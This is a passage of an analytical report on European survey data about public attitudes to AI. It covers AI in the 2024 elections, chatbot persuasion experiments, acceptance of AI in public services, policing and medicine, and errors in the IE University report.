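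Finding out whether worried individuals feel less influenced requires comparing answers person by person, because even a firm pattern between countries wouldn't show this. In *Generative AI Generating Concerns*, Farooq, van den Hoogen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,929 people in the Netherlands, Germany and Poland in three waves around the 2024 European Parliament elections. People who reported more contact with AI-generated election content were more concerned about AI's threat to democracy, the opposite of the pattern between countries. However, contact is not the same as influence, and worried people may also notice or suspect AI more often.

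Farooq and colleagues found that reported contact with AI content in general was associated with a better opinion of how fair the election was, while reported contact with AI disinformation slightly worsened that opinion. In a second survey after the elections, Farooq, van Hoof and de Vreese found that people often reported contact with AI-written text but were especially concerned about AI video.

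### How common were AI fakes in the 2024 campaigns?

Fact-checkers and researchers found few AI fakes. Simon and Altay cite the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, which counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In another study, cited by the Brandt School Bulletin, AI content made up 1.1% of the verified disinformation in the European elections. The Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz similarly concluded in *Even without a flood of deepfakes, disinformation still overshadowed this year's EP-elections* (2024) that ordinary disinformation was a serious problem but the expected flood of deepfakes never came.

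Many of the fakes that appeared were crude. *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections* (Farooq and de Vreese, 2024) describes an expert session where a Croatian researcher said that informed users could recognise most of the fakes in Croatia's parliamentary election. In the best-known European case, a fake recording of a candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral in Slovakia two days before the 2023 vote. The candidate's side lost, but Simon and Altay consider existing divisions and distrust in Slovak society likelier reasons.

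Such counts miss fakes that went undetected or spread in private messages. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects on the 2024 elections but not subtle ones. Their evidence is also limited to the tools and campaigns of 2024, and AI has improved greatly since.

### How well can AI persuade voters now?

Chatbots have persuaded people much more effectively than adverts in experiments. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, review a study in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

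The newest results come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, against 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

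Much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also have sizable effects on political behaviour.

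A real campaign would find this harder because it would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the study of American voters knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Vargiu and Nai add that real voters hear competing messages and can leave the conversation. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. The IE question on influence listed adverts, fake news and viral posts, but not conversation, which is the form of AI persuasion with the strongest evidence.

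### Would an AI app be a good voting adviser?

The app in the 2024 survey resembles existing voting-advice applications, which compare a person's answers on political issues with party or candidate positions that experts must prepare in advance. Chatbots that search the web can cover more questions and explain the answers, but they can also give answers that sound confident but are false, or that favour one ideology, according to *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections*. In the candidate experiments that Vargiu and Nai review, most of the AI's claims were accurate, but its claims for right-leaning candidates were less accurate, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stick to facts.

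Another problem with letting the app cast the vote is that it has to predict a choice its user never made. *Generative AI voting* simulated AI representatives that voted for people in three US presidential elections and in a vote on city projects. It found that fair methods of combining votes made the overall result resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies. But the app can still get individual people's votes wrong when the overall result is sound, and a user would care about their own vote.

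Respondents to the IE question could not accept the app's advice without also letting it vote for them. Some of the 79% who said no might be willing to use it to choose a candidate and then vote themselves.

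## Which tasks would Europeans let AI do?

In 2024, most respondents accepted AI for matching job seekers with work, managing traffic, processing tax returns and deciding on welfare, usually if a person supervised it. Respondents split almost evenly on visas, and nearly two thirds rejected AI for parole decisions. Three quarters wanted the police and the military to use AI. Far fewer would believe an AI's diagnosis over a doctor's or work for an AI boss.

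### Six public services

IE University asked people whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of decision. For each, they could favour full automation, favour AI with "some human supervision", or oppose the use of AI.

| Task | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against | Share of supporters who wanted supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to opportunities | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% | 69% |
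| Optimising city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% | 71% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% | 75% |
| Deciding who gets welfare, and how much | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% | 79% |
| Assessing eligibility for immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% | 80% |
| Determining eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% | 78% |

No more than a quarter of respondents supported fully automating any task, so every majority in favour of using AI depends on people who would allow it only under supervision. The report describes 58.6% of respondents as trusting AI to decide on welfare, but only 12.4% would let it do so without supervision.

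The question doesn't define supervision, so some respondents may have pictured an official approving every decision and others an official checking one case in a hundred. Supervision can also fail in practice. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people who monitor automated systems can lose track of what is happening and find it harder to step in.

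### Why job matching but not parole?

In its launch statement, IE University said the public was more cautious about "personal or legally sensitive matters" and gave welfare and tax returns as examples, but majorities accepted AI for both. The statement left out visas and parole, which fit the description better and drew the most opposition.

How much a mistake could harm one person explains the order fairly well. A job seeker can ignore a bad suggestion, and a badly timed traffic light delays each driver by a minute. A wrong tax bill or a wrongly refused benefit costs a household money, but much of this work is applying fixed rules, and people can usually appeal. A wrong visa decision can keep a family apart, and a wrong parole decision can keep someone in prison needlessly or free someone who goes on to hurt others. Parole also depends on predicting what a particular person will do.

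People seem to dislike that kind of prediction in policing too. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a discussion of several police uses of AI. Participants objected most to software that assesses the risk an individual poses. Under certain conditions, they generally accepted live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a police watchlist.

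The Center didn't ask for reasons, so other explanations are possible. Job sites and navigation apps have made the two most popular uses familiar. Some people may have been thinking more about immigration or crime than about AI, for example if they feared software would be too lenient. The wording also helped job matching, because "connecting job seekers to opportunities" sounds purely beneficial. A question about AI rejecting applicants would probably have drawn less support.

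### The UK, Poland and Romania

| Against AI for | United Kingdom | Poland | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job matching | 31.4% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Traffic | 35.7% | 16.5% | 16.0% |
| Tax returns | 51.4% | 26.8% | 24.5% |
| Welfare | 61.0% | 30.0% | 21.3% |
| Visas | 65.8% | 42.6% | 29.1% |
| Parole | 79.5% | 57.0% | 44.2% |

Britons were the most opposed to every use except job matching, where opposition was two points higher in France. Romanians were the least opposed to every use, tied with Germans on traffic. The gap between the UK and Romania was about 20 points on job matching and traffic but 40 on welfare. Romania was the only country where a majority (55.8%) accepted AI for parole, and most of that majority wanted supervision.

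People in all three countries nevertheless ranked the tasks in almost the same order. The only exception was that Romanians were slightly more opposed to AI for tax returns than for welfare, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's acceptance of AI for a given task therefore depends on both their country's general attitude to AI and the task itself.

Romanians may prefer software because they distrust their officials. In the 2023 question on who should regulate AI, Romanians rarely chose their own government. But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because Spaniards chose theirs about as rarely, and 72.5% of them opposed using AI for parole decisions.

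### Approval and awareness

Most respondents (86.5%) said governments should get citizens' approval before using AI for these six services. The share ranged from 80.7% in Germany to 89.9% in Poland, so people who welcome AI want a say in its use as much as people who don't.

It is unclear how governments would get that approval, which could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or each person's consent. The question also covered all six services at once, so someone who wanted a say on parole but not on traffic lights could not say so. Like the automation question, it included no drawbacks.

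Most respondents (60.9%) said no when asked, "Are you aware if your government uses AI to deliver some public services?" The report interprets this as being unaware that their governments do so, but people who believed their government used no AI could also have answered no. The share answering no was highest in Germany (78.7%), the UK (73.7%) and Sweden (71.4%), and lowest in Romania (32.9%). Countries with a high share were not always more opposed to government use of AI, since Germans were among the most willing to accept it for traffic and job matching.

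### Police and military use

In the same survey, 74.9% said the police and military should use AI to support their operations. Support was highest in Romania (84.7%) and Poland (84.0%) and lowest in France (67.9%), Spain (68.3%) and the UK (68.6%).

The question covered two institutions that people may judge differently. A respondent who wanted AI in the army but not on the street had to give one answer for both. The question's only example was "using facial recognition and biometric data for surveillance", although AI can also help an army plan deliveries or choose targets. It also offered no option for human supervision. Davies wrote in the Euronews headline that Europeans "trust it for facial recognition", but the question didn't mention trust, and facial recognition was only an example.

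Support rose with age, from 70.1% of people aged 18–24 to 79.7% of those 65 and over. Support fell with age for most other uses with published age results, such as the voting app. The report gives no age results for the six public services.

Commenting on the answers, Ikhlaq Sidhu, dean of IE University's School of Science and Technology, told CNBC, "It is not clear that the public has thought about the ramifications," according to Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI*.

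British surveys give Sidhu some support. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) is based on a January 2025 survey of a random sample of 3,920 people in England and Wales. Only a quarter had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of the technology. In a survey of 1,001 people a year later, about 10% felt confident that they knew a lot about how and when it is used, according to an article by the psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray on the University of Reading's research blog. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, based on a June 2025 survey, also reports that many people don't know how little regulation exists.

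Support is still high when people get more detailed questions. In the Home Office survey, 64% supported police use of facial recognition, 11% opposed it, and a quarter took neither side. The British figures in the IE survey were 68.6% for and 31.4% against. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that a forced choice can make opposition look much larger than it is. The Home Office oversees the police and so has an interest in the result, but POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, notes that independent studies found similar support. As in the IE survey, older people were more supportive.

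The Home Office also found that acceptance depends heavily on circumstances. Of those surveyed, 81% accepted live facial recognition at airports, but 37% accepted it on residential streets. In high-crime areas, 45% considered it always acceptable, compared with 14% in low-crime areas. Even among those who had said the police should never use it to find suspects, 54% accepted it for murder cases.

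Many supporters have worries too. In the Home Office survey, 68% were concerned that others could misuse or hack the technology, and 49% that it could identify the wrong person. Ritchie and Gray found that almost 80% were comfortable with the police using it to search for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns about live facial recognition, a result compatible with majority support.

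In a poll for ECNL (2022), a European legal organisation that works on civil liberties, 74% of Poles were uncomfortable with facial recognition in public spaces. Two years later, 84% said yes to the IE question. Opinion may have changed, but the wording probably explains more of the difference, because the ECNL result concerns public spaces in general and the IE question names the police and the military.

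A January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries asked about police and military AI separately, which avoided the main flaw in the IE question. Five of the countries (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK) are also in the IE survey. The police questions, described in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026), covered six uses, including live facial recognition and crime prediction. For military AI, Jungherr and colleagues found that support fell as automation increased and was lower for lethal uses. Weapons that kill without human control had the least support in every country. The 74.9% in the IE survey therefore can't count as support for such weapons.

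### Medicine, parliament and companionship

In the 2023 survey, IE University asked people to imagine that a doctor and an AI system had given them different diagnoses. Overall, 18% would trust the AI more, from 11% in the UK and France to 27% in Sweden. Age made little difference, with every group between 14% and 21%. The question was only about cases where the doctor and the AI disagree, so the results don't show how many people would welcome a doctor who uses AI.

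In 2024, 34.9% of respondents said they would trust AI tools to summarise parliamentary debates accurately. The share was 49.5% among people aged 18 to 24 and 23.7% among those aged 65 and over. Britons were the least trusting (20.9%) and Romanians the most (49.0%).

The same survey found that 20.8% of respondents would consider an AI companion capable of conversation, companionship and "potentially forming a 'romantic' relationship". Men (26.2%) were more open to it than women (15.6%), and Poles (37.1%) were far more open than the French (9.5%). Because the question combined all three, some who said yes may have wanted only someone to talk to.

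### The 2025 answers, and why they show no trend

IE University found in 2025 that 18.8% of respondents would let an AI manage their personal finances, such as savings and investments. Estonians were the most willing (29.3%) and the Dutch the least (7.6%). Only 9.7% preferred a flawless AI boss to a human one who sometimes makes mistakes. Those who chose the human either didn't believe the AI would be flawless or objected to taking orders from a machine, however well it performed. Most respondents (77.2%) also preferred their child to learn only from human teachers rather than with the help of AI, so people don't always accept AI even when a human stays involved.

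The 2025 report calls such results "signs of growing distrust of automation". But the Center had not asked these questions before, so it couldn't tell whether distrust had grown. The 2024 figure for welfare (58.6%) is much higher than the 2025 figure for finances (18.8%), but the tasks differ, and the 2024 question offered supervision as an option. Without that option, support for AI in welfare could have been as low as 12.4%, below the figure for finances.

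Wording affects the results just as much within a single year. According to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. It might be that few of them would want an AI boss, since software can decide schedules or orders without being in charge of anyone.

### How public servants differed

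The 47 public servants are too few and too unusual to represent government employees, but some gaps between them and the citizens are wide.

| 2024 answer | Citizens | Public servants |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of government use of AI | 39.1% | 77.8% |
| Governments should get approval first | 86.5% | 54.5% |
| Accept AI for tax returns | 64.9% | 86.4% |
| Accept AI for traffic | 77.4% | 97.8% |
| Accept AI for job matching without supervision | 24.5% | 96.0% |
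| Against AI for parole | 64.0% | 62.2% |

The 96.0% for full automation is hard to believe, though the report's text matches its original chart, which also shows 2.0% for supervised AI and 2.0% against. The next highest share for full automation was 42.2%, for traffic, and citizens gave almost identical answers on traffic and job matching.

A share of 2.0% is also impossible in a sample of 47, where one person is 2.1%. The Center may have rounded 45, 1 and 1 out of 47 to whole percentages and then added a zero after the decimal point. Or someone may have entered the total in favour of AI, with or without supervision, as the share for full automation. Only the raw data could show what happened, though the second mistake would make the answers resemble those on traffic, where nearly everyone accepted AI but most wanted supervision.

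### Two errors on the 2024 summary page

Citizens gave their government's use of technology an average rating of 2.8 out of 5, just below "fair" (3), according to the chart in the IE University report. The ten country ratings also average 2.8. The report's summary page, however, says that citizens approve, "with a score of 3.23 over 5". That figure was probably copied by mistake from the public servants' rating, which was 3.2.

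The Center asked which technologies people thought they would have access to within ten years. Medical devices for monitoring patients remotely were expected by 75%, and humanoid robots for household chores by 57%. The same page describes these people as "in favor of" the devices and "endorsing" the robots, but the question measured what they expected, not what they supported.
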